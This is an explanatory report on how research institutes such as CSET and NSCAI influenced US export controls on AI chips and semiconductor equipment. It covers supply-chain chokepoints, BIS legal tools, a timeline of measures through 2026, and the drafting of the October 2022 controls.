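# How research institutes influence US export controls on AI chips and semiconductors

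## How US chip controls work and who researches them

US export controls on AI chips require sellers to get the federal government's permission before sending certain chips, or the machines and software for making them, to certain places or buyers, or for certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Since 2019, BIS has used them mainly against China. It first restricted sales to individual companies, such as the telecoms firm Huawei, and in October 2022 it began restricting the whole country's access to advanced computing. Officials say they want to keep the US lead in advanced chips and AI, and to slow China's use of both for military and intelligence purposes.

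Researchers outside government published versions of several of these measures before BIS adopted them. Some worked at universities, others at policy institutes in Washington or on a commission Congress had set up. A few later took government jobs on chip policy. Their influence is hard to establish because officials, companies and members of Congress were often discussing the same ideas at the same time.

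### From design to finished chip

Engineers at US companies such as Nvidia and AMD design AI chips, laying out billions of transistors with electronic design automation (EDA) software. Two US firms, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the EDA market along with Siemens EDA, a German-owned business with roots in the US. Nvidia has no chip factory of its own, so it sends the finished design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others.

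The foundry for the most advanced chips is usually TSMC, in Taiwan. *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025) cites an estimate that TSMC makes 92 percent of the most advanced chips that US companies design. Inside the factory, a lithography machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a coated disc of silicon. Other machines etch material away, deposit new layers and check for defects, and the cycle repeats until the circuit is complete.

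Few companies can build those machines. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, the most advanced kind, and it dominates the market for the next most advanced, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV). Tokyo Electron of Japan and the US firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sell much of the other equipment. Even ASML's machines are partly American, because they contain subsystems built in California and Connecticut.

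The processor sits idle if data reaches it too slowly, so chip designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips, right beside it. In 2023, the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung had 53 and 38 percent of the HBM market, and the US firm Micron had the remaining 9 percent, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. In the last step, packaging, TSMC or another specialist mounts the processor and memory on a shared base and connects them. Regulators worry that a company without the newest factories can also use packaging to join several older chips and make up some of the lost performance.

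A chokepoint is a supply that advanced chipmaking needs and that only a few firms in the US or allied countries can provide. The US holds some chokepoints, chiefly in design, software and certain equipment, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan hold others. The US can therefore restrict only some of these supplies on its own. To restrict the rest, it needs allied governments to pass similar rules, or a legal way to control goods that no American company made. China is strong in raw materials such as gallium and rare earths, and has restricted exports of them in response to US controls.

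### What a license requirement does

The legal basis for US chip controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For years before it, presidents had relied on emergency economic powers to keep export controls in force. Congress put the system into permanent law and left most decisions about what to restrict to the executive branch. This discretion is broad enough that Bradford and colleagues describe the main constraints on export control policy as political rather than legal. A researcher can therefore influence the rules substantially by persuading a few officials, without a vote in Congress.

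An exporter must first check whether US law covers the item. It covers nearly everything of US origin and a good deal made elsewhere. The exporter then checks whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of sensitive goods, software and technical data. A chip above the limits on that list needs a license for China, whoever the buyer is. An item that is not on the list may still need one because of who will receive it or what they will do with it. In October 2022, for example, BIS began requiring licenses for goods going to Chinese factories that make logic chips of the 16-nanometer generation or newer. (The nanometer figures are industry labels and no longer measure anything on the chip.) Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, point out that BIS also restricted services at that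 time. US citizens and companies now needed a license to help such factories, even if no American product was involved.

Exporters that need a license may still get one, and their chances depend on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the application unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh the circumstances of each sale. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy also review applications, and disagreements go to a committee that BIS chairs.

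The name of a license review policy can mislead about how often BIS grants licenses. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) found that case-by-case review of semiconductor items for China had historically ended mostly in approvals. Review policies can also change. Huawei faced a presumption of denial from 2019, but in 2020 BIS began to consider licenses for its fourth-generation mobile technology case by case. In January 2026, BIS moved some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, out of the presumption of denial, which Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) called a significant change. Those chips still required a license. An institute can therefore persuade the government to adopt a control without persuading it about who should receive licenses.

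### Reaching named companies and foreign factories

The Entity List is BIS's list of organizations to which exports need a license. A listing can have drastic effects. In 2018 BIS listed the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua over the alleged theft of trade secrets from Micron. Khan recounts that Applied Materials' staff left Fujian Jinhua's new $6 billion plant the same day and that engineers from Lam Research, KLA and ASML soon followed. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019. Khan suggests that ASML, a Dutch company selling Dutch machines, may have joined the withdrawal because a lithography machine is of little use without the American tools used alongside it.

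The list covers only the companies it names, so a listed company can get around it by setting up a new subsidiary or buying through a firm that BIS has not listed. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap by extending the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed entities, but it suspended this Affiliates Rule within weeks as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension now runs to January 10, 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

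After BIS listed Huawei in 2019, US suppliers needed licenses to sell to the company, but TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan. BIS responded in 2020 with a special version of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Because almost every foundry uses some American tools, factories almost anywhere then needed BIS's permission to make chips for Huawei. Under the separate de minimis rule, US controls can also apply to a foreign product that contains enough controlled US content. The threshold is 25 percent for many goods going to China.

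BIS has widened this reach several times since. Allen and Goldston read the December 2024 version as covering specified foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains even one US-origin chip, and they read its definition of "US-origin" as including effectively every chip in the world. BIS exempted countries that align their own controls with US controls, so the rule is partly a bargaining tool.

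### Why BIS acts first and takes comments later

Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and collect public comments before issuing a final version, but BIS does not have to. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from those steps and from the usual court review, although the President must give two congressional committees advance notice of changes. Before the 2018 law, the Export Administration Act contained a similar exemption, according to ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work.

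The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues many chip controls as interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented, because Chinese buyers would learn from a proposal exactly what to stockpile. The most recent is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on overseas data centers. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and is open for comment until January 19, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

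This speed makes influence harder to trace. In ordinary rulemaking, the comments show who asked for what before the agency decided. Comments on an interim final rule arrive after the decision. They may shape the next rule, but the evidence of who influenced the current one is in meetings, emails and people's memories. Even who wrote a rule can be unclear. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule and directed its release.

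### The main measures since 2019

Most of the dates below come from *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. The Japanese and Dutch dates come from Caixin Global's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025).

| Date | Measure | Main tool |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | BIS lists Huawei, with a presumption of denial | Entity List |
| May 2020 | BIS extends its reach to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei | Foreign direct product rule |
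| December 2020 | BIS lists SMIC, China's leading foundry | Entity List |
| October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for all of China | Commerce Control List, end-use and services controls |
| July 2023 | Japan's controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment take effect | Japanese law |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands begins requiring licenses for certain advanced equipment | Dutch law |
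| October 2023 | BIS tightens its chip limits, which now catch Nvidia's A800 and H800 | Commerce Control List |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts HBM and more equipment, and lists 140 entities | Commerce Control List, foreign direct product rule, Entity List |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Country tiers |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a license for Nvidia's H20 | License requirement |
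| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule | Policy announcement |
| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 and AMD MI308 sales to China, with 15 percent of proceeds for the government | Licensing decision |
| September 2025 | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule | Entity List |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Stay of a rule |
| January 2026 | BIS moves the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review | Review policy |
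| November 2026 | BIS restricts chips for data centers serving Chinese firms, adds license requirements for five countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | End-use and country controls |

Nearly every entry up to January 2025 records a tightening of the controls. Since then officials have both tightened and loosened them, so an account of what outside researchers achieved has to cover the loosening too.

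### Who does the research

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Georgetown University founded in 2019, is the main university center in the field. In a 2020 brief typical of CSET's early work, Khan went through the Commerce Control List category by category and recorded what it covered for China. The list included EUV machines but not etching tools, EDA software or graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI. Officials could use such an inventory whatever policy they favored, which is one reason its influence is hard to determine.

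Policy institutes are more likely to make recommendations, and they differ in their focus, positions and funders. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) focus on national security. RAND does much of its research under contract to the government. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is a membership organization that also employs scholars, including several former officials. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) has been warier of broad controls, warning that they reduce the sales US firms rely on to fund research. The Institute for Progress, a younger group working on innovation policy, has argued against selling advanced AI chips to China.

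Researchers at the same institute can take different positions on the controls. At CSIS, Allen and Goldston recommended ways to make them more effective, while Scott Kennedy published a 2024 essay titled "How America's War on Chinese Tech Backfired."

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) had more official standing than a think tank because Congress created it to advise legislators and the President. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it until it finished its work in 2021. The commission could also draft text for legislators to use.

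Other analysts mostly gather facts about companies. SemiAnalysis sells research on the chip industry to investors and firms. WireScreen sells data on who owns and controls Chinese businesses, and C4ADS, a nonprofit, traces illicit networks through shipping records, company registries and similar sources. Their work may lead to an investigation or a new name on the Entity List rather than a change to the text of a rule.

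### Five tests of influence

Timing is the easiest thing to check. A proposal has to reach officials before they decide on a measure, and they may decide months before BIS publishes anything. An unusual definition or a particular numerical limit that appears in both the paper and the rule is much better evidence of influence than a general idea such as "restrict AI chips". Differences between the paper and the rule also matter, because they show what officials rejected.

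A known channel is a route by which the work reached the people drafting the rule, such as a briefing, a study they commissioned, or an author they hired. Hiring is suggestive, but officials may hire an author because they already share the author's views. The fourth test is whether officials have testified to the influence or cited the work. How much a citation shows depends on its purpose. The Congressional Research Service cites CSET and CSIS several times in its report, mostly to explain rules that BIS had already issued. Those citations are good evidence that Congress's own analysts rely on the institutes, but almost no evidence that the institutes shaped the rules.

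The hardest part of judging an institute's influence is working out what would probably have happened without it. Bradford and colleagues note that most scholars explain the chip controls by rivalry between the US and China, and they add each country's domestic institutions as a further cause. Neither explanation requires a policy institute. The 2018 law had also required BIS to review emerging technologies, and Khan wrote in October 2020 that the agency was already considering tighter controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Some control on AI chips was arguably likely with or without outside advice, so it is more promising to look for influence on the form and date of the controls. Other decisions have obvious causes besides the institutes' work. The Congressional Research Service links the 2025 approval of the H20 to reported lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, and the suspension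 of the Affiliates Rule to a bargain with Beijing.

The fact that a control matches an institute's earlier proposal proves little by itself about the institute's influence. Suppose there are a hundred possible controls, and institutes have published proposals for sixty of them. If BIS adopted ten of the hundred for its own reasons, without anyone there having read the papers, an average of six would still match a published proposal.

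In one of those six cases, an institute calls in March for a license requirement on a machine that cleans wafers, and BIS imposes one in September. The institute tells its donors that it shaped the rule, because the paper came first and the content matches. But BIS had started drafting the previous November, after an American toolmaker reported suspicious orders, and the paper's author had heard about the orders from the same toolmaker. Nobody mentions the fifty-four proposals that led to no rule. The institute's claim would be stronger if the rule had repeated an unusual detail from the paper, such as a cutoff of 73 wafers an hour that meant nothing to the toolmaker's engineers, or if the official who drafted the rule remembered taking the number from the paper.

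## Mapping the supply chain for inputs China cannot replace

CSET's researchers studied chip controls by working out what Chinese chip factories have to buy abroad and which countries could refuse to supply them. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) argued that the US, Japan and the Netherlands should stop selling China the machines for making advanced chips. CSET released that paper in April 2020 with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In January 2021 it published a map of the whole industry, *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), and a set of policy options, *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021).

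In these papers, researchers divide the supply chain into segments, find which countries supply each one, check whether China could get a substitute, estimate what exporters would lose, and then choose a control. Lithography is the best example of this method because Khan and Flynn gave it the highest priority.

### Segments and suppliers

Khan and colleagues divide the industry into research, chip design, fabrication, and assembly and testing, and the inputs those stages use: equipment, materials, EDA software and core IP (ready-made pieces of chip design that companies license). They subdivide most of these again, with about ten entries for lithography alone.

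For each main segment, they estimated how much of the industry's value it adds and what share of the market each country's firms held. They multiplied the two and added up the results to get each country's share of the whole industry. Fabrication, for example, adds 38.4 percent of the value, and Chinese firms had 7 percent of that segment's market, which contributes about 2.7 percentage points to China's total of 6 percent. US firms had 39 percent of the whole industry, and firms from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe together had 53 percent.

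These shares are a poor guide to which countries can cut off another's supply. EDA software adds just 1.5 percent of the value, but chip designers cannot work without it, and US firms held 96 percent of the market. So Khan and colleagues also rated China's ability in each smaller subdivision. The chokepoints are the items where they rated that ability low or absent. The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, based mostly on 2019 data.

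Khan considered chokepoints most robust when the item is physical and hard to copy, expensive, dependent on know-how that engineers learn on the job, and available from few suppliers. EDA software is weaker on the first criterion because it can be pirated, and piracy is common in China.

Lithography meets every criterion. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon sold immersion DUV machines. Khan and Flynn also found that the existing rules covered every EUV machine but missed the more advanced immersion machines, and that governments usually granted licenses for the lithography equipment the rules did cover.

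### Looking for substitutes

China's lithography firm, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, had reportedly developed a machine for 90-nanometer chips and was planning an immersion machine for 28-nanometer chips. Khan found no factory using the firm's machines for mass production, and expected the immersion model to run at less than a third of the speed of the leading ones. ASML sold its first EUV machine in 2010 and took another decade to make the technology viable for mass production. CSET estimated that China would need at least ten years to build a commercial EUV machine and might never manage it, though Khan wrote that "a surprise is possible."

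A factory without the newest machines can also use older ones to make more advanced chips. TSMC first made its 7-nanometer chips with immersion machines and only later adopted EUV machines. Blocking EUV alone would therefore have left China a way to reach about 7 nanometers, which is a good reason to block immersion machines as well.

Beijing's spending also suggested that substitutes would come slowly. One state chip fund had spent $12.7 billion by 2017, with 65 percent going to factories and 8 percent to makers of equipment and materials. Much of the money in effect helped Chinese factories buy foreign machines.

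Earlier export controls had mixed results. Fujian Jinhua had halted operations after its foreign suppliers withdrew. Khan also cited a 1986 CIA estimate that the Soviet Union, then eight or nine years behind in chips, would have been another decade behind without Western technology. But by then the Soviets had acquired more than 3,000 Western machines despite the controls, enough to equip 24 factories. And when the US stopped Chinese supercomputing centers from buying Intel processors, the centers switched to Chinese-designed ones. That case is weaker evidence about lithography, because China had no comparable product ready.

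### What exporters and China would lose

Khan estimated exporters' losses from a ban as lost gross margin, which is revenue minus the cost of the goods sold, because exporters would not have to build the machines they could no longer sell. Forecasters expected factories in China to spend $13.2 billion on equipment in 2021. US, Japanese and Dutch firms had 94 percent of that market, or about $12.5 billion, and 45 percent of their share was gross margin, or $5.6 billion a year. Khan assumed sales would stay depressed for two years, so a ban covering every factory in China would cost exporters $11.2 billion.

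Khan arrived at two years by assuming that the world would want the same number of chips wherever they were made. If China could not build a factory, someone else eventually would, and would buy the same machines. A new factory takes about three years to build, and Khan subtracted one year to account for order backlogs, advance notice of the controls and toolmakers shipping equipment before construction ends. If the replacement factories never appeared, exporters would lose the $5.6 billion every year. Khan described the loss estimates as "only illustrative."

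The loss also depends on which generations of chips the control covers. A stricter cutoff catches more of China's factories and costs exporters more.

| Chips covered | Main tools affected | Cost of the chips China could still make, compared with 5 nm | Exporters' lost gross margin | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm and below | Immersion lithography | 25 times | $8.2 billion | Moderately effective at first, because China already had many of the machines |
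| 28 nm and below | Immersion lithography and tools for new transistor materials | 13 times | $6.3 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm and below | Tools for advanced transistor structures | 5 times | $920 million | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm and below | EUV lithography | Less than twice | Minimal | A fallback that may have too little effect |

Khan and Flynn asked for the 45-nanometer cutoff in 2020. By 2021, Khan called it the boldest choice and described 28 or 16 nanometers as "more sustainably effective." Moving the cutoff from 28 to 16 nanometers would have cut the exporters' loss by about 85 percent.

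The estimates cover all factory equipment, and Khan gave no separate figure for lithography. But Khan argued that a factory that cannot get a lithography machine will not buy the etching and deposition tools for the same production line. A ban on ASML's and Nikon's machines could therefore cost US toolmakers a lot, even if Washington did not restrict their products.

Khan and Flynn estimated that the 45-nanometer ban would reduce Chinese firms' share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent. Measured in transistors instead of silicon wafers, which gives more weight to advanced chips, their share would fall from 3 to 0.2 percent. This estimate is close to a forecast that China would drop out of advanced chipmaking, and it relies on some generous assumptions. Khan and Flynn treated each factory site as if it made only the most advanced type of chip it could, and they included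 production that firms had only planned. They also assumed that Chinese factories could not keep their imported machines running for long without foreign repairs. In an endnote, they calculated that if governments spared foreign-owned factories in China, the transistor-weighted share of all factories in the country would fall only from 6.1 to 3.3 percent.

### Three goals and a decision tree

Khan grouped the possible controls under three goals, with options numbered 1A to 8.

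| Goal | Option | What governments would control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow China's building of chip factories | 1A | Lithography machines only |
| | 1B | Chokepoints in other chipmaking equipment |
| | 1C | All the chipmaking equipment in 1A and 1B |
| | 2 | Photomasks (the stencils for circuit patterns), photoresists (light-sensitive coatings) and tools for making masks |
| | 3 | EDA software that supports Chinese factories |
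| 2. Slow China's progress in chip design | 4A | EDA software for Chinese chip designers |
| | 4B | Licenses to foreign chip designs |
| | 5 | Process design kits, the files describing how a factory makes its chips |
| 3. Control China's access to chips | 6A | Chips leaving US, Taiwanese and South Korean factories |
| | 6B | Chips made abroad with US or allied equipment or software |
| | 6C | Chips made abroad from US or allied designs |
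| | 7 | Exports of chip designs to China |
| | 8 | Large purchases of cloud computing |

The decision tree starts with controls on chip factories, because Khan thought they were more likely to work than controls on chip design. If the Netherlands will take part, governments can restrict lithography alone (1A) or all the equipment chokepoints (1C). If it refuses, the US and Japan can lead controls on other machines (1B). Governments would turn to chip design only if the factory controls fail or are politically impossible, since restricting design software and licenses could hurt US and British firms.

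The next step depends on which controls have worked. If China cannot build advanced factories, it has to import advanced chips, and governments can use options 6A to 6C to decide who gets them. If China has the factories but still lacks good designers, governments also have to keep foreign designs out of those factories, which is the purpose of option 7. In either case, they would vet large cloud purchases, because a Chinese company could otherwise rent the chips it could not buy. Regulators returned to this idea years later, for data centers abroad. If China succeeds at both fabrication and design, controls on chip sales can presumably achieve little more.

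Khan saw good arguments both for controlling only lithography machines and for controlling all chipmaking equipment. Lithography machines are specific to particular generations of chips, so officials can write a precise rule, and they need the cooperation of only two other governments. Controlling all the equipment is more complicated, but it means the US gives up some of its own sales before asking the Dutch and Japanese to give up theirs. It also makes it harder for China to get around the controls by spending billions of dollars a year on lithography alone.

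Khan attached several conditions. Officials should review export license applications under a presumption of denial, not case by case. The controls should cover technical data as well as machines, because otherwise foreign firms could keep repairing the equipment China already had. And governments should broadly allow sales of finished chips for peaceful commercial uses. Chinese customers were spending far more on foreign chips than the $15 billion a year the Chinese government spent on subsidies, so a broad chip ban risked severely damaging the US industry. Khan and Flynn added that banning chip sales too early would push Chinese buyers toward Chinese factories.

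Even for AI chips, Khan wanted sellers to begin by reporting who was buying which chips and how many, with narrow controls to follow if necessary. The cutoff for those controls could be a level of performance that only data center chips would reach. The October 2022 controls went further on chips than Khan had recommended.

### The argument from allied advantage

The argument for joint controls is that a chip factory needs every type of machine on its production line, so countries that together supply all of one type can stop production by refusing to sell it, even if China obtains everything else. While they refuse, China has to import its advanced chips, and chip exporters can deny them to its military or surveillance agencies.

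No single country controls every important input. By Khan's count, the Netherlands alone can block exports of EUV lithography machines, but blocking immersion lithography machines also takes Japan. Blocking tools for atomic layer etching, which removes material in extremely thin layers, takes the US, Japan and the United Kingdom, and blocking photoresists takes Japan, the US and South Korea. The US could block EDA software alone, though the software is easy to pirate, but it makes no advanced lithography machines. Together these countries can block nearly all the ways China could equip and supply an advanced chip factory.

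The same reasoning counts against unilateral US controls on products that other countries also make. Chinese buyers would switch to a Japanese or Dutch competitor, so US firms would lose revenue and China would lose very little. Khan gave the example of satellites, where strict US controls had encouraged foreign manufacturers to take customers that American firms could not serve. The recommendation was therefore to control an item only if all the countries that produce it did so together.

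Other institutes made similar arguments. CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), also published that April, called on the leading technology democracies to take a new approach to high-end exports, using semiconductors as its example. ITIF (2020) proposed that allies develop chip technology together as well as protect it. US officials had already pressed the Dutch government in 2019 to stop an EUV sale by ASML to China. Khan and Flynn praised the Dutch decision not to renew the license, so their paper cannot have caused it. If CSET influenced later lithography controls, it is more likely to have influenced those on immersion machines.

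### NSCAI's goal of a two-generation lead

NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) recommended that the US, the Netherlands and Japan adopt a presumption of denial for exports of EUV and immersion machines to China. The commission wanted the US to stay two generations ahead of China in designing and making advanced chips, and it paired the controls with a tax credit for investment in the US industry. Each generation roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given area. By Khan's figures, China's best factories were then three generations, or six years, behind the leaders, so a two-generation lead would be about four years.

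That lead depended heavily on other countries. Only TSMC and Samsung were making 5-nanometer chips. In remarks quoted by the consulting firm WestExec, Bob Work, who helped lead the commission, warned that China could go from two generations behind to two generations ahead if it absorbed Taiwan.

NSCAI clearly used CSET's research. It cited Khan's January 2021 brief on what the lithography machines can do, and again when it suggested atomic layer etching as a later target, with the same two partners, Japan and the United Kingdom. Its list of lithography-related items to control (resist processing tools, light sources, mirrors and laser amplifiers) also appears in Khan's brief. The citations and specific overlaps are strong evidence that CSET influenced the commission, but they don't establish whether either of them influenced BIS.

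The commission also drafted an executive order with a test for future export controls. Officials would have to target chokepoints where a control would hurt a rival's military capabilities more than US industry. They would also need to set a clear objective that accounted for how long the rival would take to develop its own version, and coordinate with allies who make the same product. The draft described the purpose as slowing competitors, not stopping them. A White House advisory panel had similarly concluded in early 2017 that policy could slow the spread of chip technology but not prevent it, according to Electronic Design.

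Like Khan, NSCAI opposed sweeping controls on general-purpose chips. It proposed that sellers of high-end AI chips certify that buyers would not use the chips for human rights abuses, and send BIS quarterly reports of their sales to China. It also doubted that the Commerce Department had enough technical expertise to design good controls, and proposed a network of federally funded research centers to help. The department's own advisory committee on emerging technologies had not met between June 2018 and May 2020.

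### Would the allies join?

Khan recognized that the Netherlands might refuse, and Japan had reasons to hesitate too. ASML earned 15 percent of its revenue in China, Tokyo Electron 18 percent and Nikon 28 percent. Nikon had only about 2 percent of the world equipment market, but if Japan stayed out, the company could sell immersion machines to the customers ASML had to turn away.

Khan suggested that governments give the affected firms research funding equal to their lost gross margin, and coordinate through a new group of chip-producing countries. The existing forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and works by consensus. NSCAI also pointed out that many allies had no legal power to impose controls outside such bodies.

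The assumption was partly right, since Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls in 2023. But in 2025 Allen and Goldston still described important gaps between US and allied legal powers. In *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP found that country-wide controls had kept only the most advanced equipment out of China, while toolmakers continued to sell it large amounts of other highly capable machinery.

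### Have substitutes come slowly?

ITIF (2024) put SMIC about five years behind TSMC and quoted the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson as saying that Chinese firms were two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. This gap fits NSCAI's goal, but it existed well before the controls, so its persistence does not prove that the controls worked.

More recent evidence is less favorable to CSET's forecast. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) report that Chinese firms are beginning to make near-frontier chips with older DUV lithography machines. They estimate that China's several hundred of these machines will print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. This production relies mostly on foreign machines already in China and on continued purchases and upgrades, which supports CSET's early concern about immersion lithography. It also counts against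 the hope that China's advanced factories would soon wear out. Khan had called that outcome speculative and noted that Chinese factories were stockpiling equipment. CSET's estimate of when China could build its own EUV machine extends into the 2030s.

Critics also argue that controls speed up the search for substitutes. Reinsch (2024) argues in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that they encourage China to develop its own tools and buy from other countries, at the expense of US technological leadership. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* counters that Beijing wanted to end its dependence on foreign equipment long before the US expanded its controls. Both can be true, because a Chinese chipmaker that can still buy from Applied Materials has less reason to risk using an untested local machine, even if Beijing has long wanted domestic equipment.

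CSET became more worried about American firms moving production abroad. In 2021 Khan had noted that Applied Materials and Lam Research kept about 90 percent of their assets in North America. CSET later reported, in *Preserving the Chokepoints*, that half of Applied Materials' manufacturing was in Singapore. Most of the reasons for such moves predated the controls, but CSET warned that ordinary US controls often would not stop shipments from overseas factories, and that using the foreign direct product rule to reach them would encourage companies to design out American technology.

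### Does dependence give usable leverage?

James Lewis of CSIS raised an early objection in *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China*, published a month after Khan and Flynn's paper. Lewis accepted that China still depended on Western technology but argued that the dependence was shrinking, that China would eventually produce chips whatever the US did, and that overly broad restrictions would hurt the US more. This is a serious objection to a general chip ban, but a weaker one to controls on a few machines, especially if the aim is to gain several years.

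Restricting exports can also weaken a country's leverage by pushing buyers to find other sources. Khan recounted that after China briefly cut rare earth exports in 2010, other countries invested in mines, and China's share of production fell from 97 percent to 71 percent by 2018. Khan took this as a reason not to fear Chinese retaliation too much, but controls on American and Dutch machines could also lead buyers to develop alternatives, although the machines are much harder to replace than a mine.

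Khan's brief recommends keeping China dependent, but also offering to drop the stricter controls if Beijing ends its chip subsidies. CNAS likewise proposed a deal on subsidies. Such a deal is in some tension with the first goal, because governments that trade the controls away also give up some of the dependence.

China has leverage of its own. Pottinger (2023) quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping called for making international production chains more dependent on China to deter foreigners from cutting off supplies. Khan listed controls on rare earths and gallium among Beijing's possible responses, but noted that China had not substantially restricted exports since the US began tightening its chip controls in 2019. Beijing later used controls on critical minerals to seek concessions in trade talks with the US, according to *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the USCC, which advises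 Congress on China. Khan had rated the gallium risk as only moderate because producers elsewhere could expand after a temporary rise in costs, but a government negotiating during a shortage may not be able to wait for that expansion.

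## How the October 2022 controls were made

When NSCAI published its final report in March 2021, several of CSET's researchers had already taken jobs at the White House. They and their colleagues spent the next year and a half turning the idea of chokepoints into a rule, and on October 7, 2022, BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. Officials followed much of what CSET and NSCAI had recommended on equipment, but went well beyond the published advice on chips.

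Most of what outsiders know about the drafting comes from the people who took part. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed 33 former Biden administration officials for a 2026 report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. The Wire China, a news outlet, spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials for an article in September 2025. The two accounts agree on the main events, but they probably share some sources, since both drew on Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and on at least one of the officials who worked on the controls. People also tend to remember their own part in a major policy as important, a risk that Chivvis and Hsia acknowledge. But they also heard from the Treasury, which had lost the argument over how strict the controls should be.

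### From the institutes to the White House

Jason Matheny, CSET's director, became a deputy assistant to the president, in a post split between the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy, and the White House science office. Tarun Chhabra, also from CSET, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security. The administration also hired Saif Khan, who had written or co-written CSET's main papers on chip controls, and Ben Buchanan, another CSET scholar who had worked on the subject.

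Chris McGuire was already a government employee when he joined the NSC's technology team. The State Department had earlier lent him to NSCAI, where he directed research. According to the Carnegie Endowment, at the NSC he worked with Chhabra and the international economics staff to identify which chokepoints would be effective and which legal powers BIS could use. Khan had done much the same analysis at CSET.

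Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy and got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments to cooperate. A former Commerce official recalled that Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in." These accounts are good evidence that Chhabra brought all or most of a plan into government. They are weaker evidence of CSET's influence, since Sullivan may have wanted Chhabra for views that Chhabra would have held without CSET.

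### From the transition to Biden's approval

During the transition before Biden took office, his incoming team received instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment. By the summer of 2021, the NSC's technology staff had set out their approach in an internal strategy paper, and the Principals Committee, the NSC's cabinet-level group, had approved it. The staff had an initial plan for the first controls by late 2021.

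The team later extended the plan from equipment to AI chips and decided to use the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign sellers as well. Neither account dates the extension, but the rule was evidently in the plan by that December. Two people told The Wire China that Sullivan asked at a Christmas party why the US wouldn't do the same to Russia if it was planning to do this to China. The US applied the rule to Russia in February 2022, immediately after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The plan for China therefore influenced the controls on Russia months before the public knew about the plan.

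Biden approved the China controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China. Former officials remember him urging them to "use a scalpel" and keep the controls narrow, although four people recall him giving a blunter instruction about economic and technological competition generally, to "go for the jugular." The Carnegie Endowment does not date the approval but says high-level deliberation delayed the plan until October. Both accounts could be right if Biden approved the policy while departments were still arguing about its details.

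### The Treasury's case for keeping China dependent

All the departments agreed that the US needed some controls, but they disagreed about how far to go and how well the controls would work. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NSC, Pentagon, State Department and Energy Department favored stricter controls, while the Treasury, Commerce Department and US Trade Representative were more cautious, with the Treasury the most vocal.

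Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, preferred to keep China dependent on American technology for longer. Treasury officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did, but they thought the US would have leverage in negotiations over AI as long as Chinese AI ran on American chips. If the US stopped selling the chips, they thought, Beijing would work harder to make its own, and China could end up nearly as capable and no longer need American suppliers. The officials mentioned China's record of stealing intellectual property and breaking promises, and their case did not depend on trusting Beijing.

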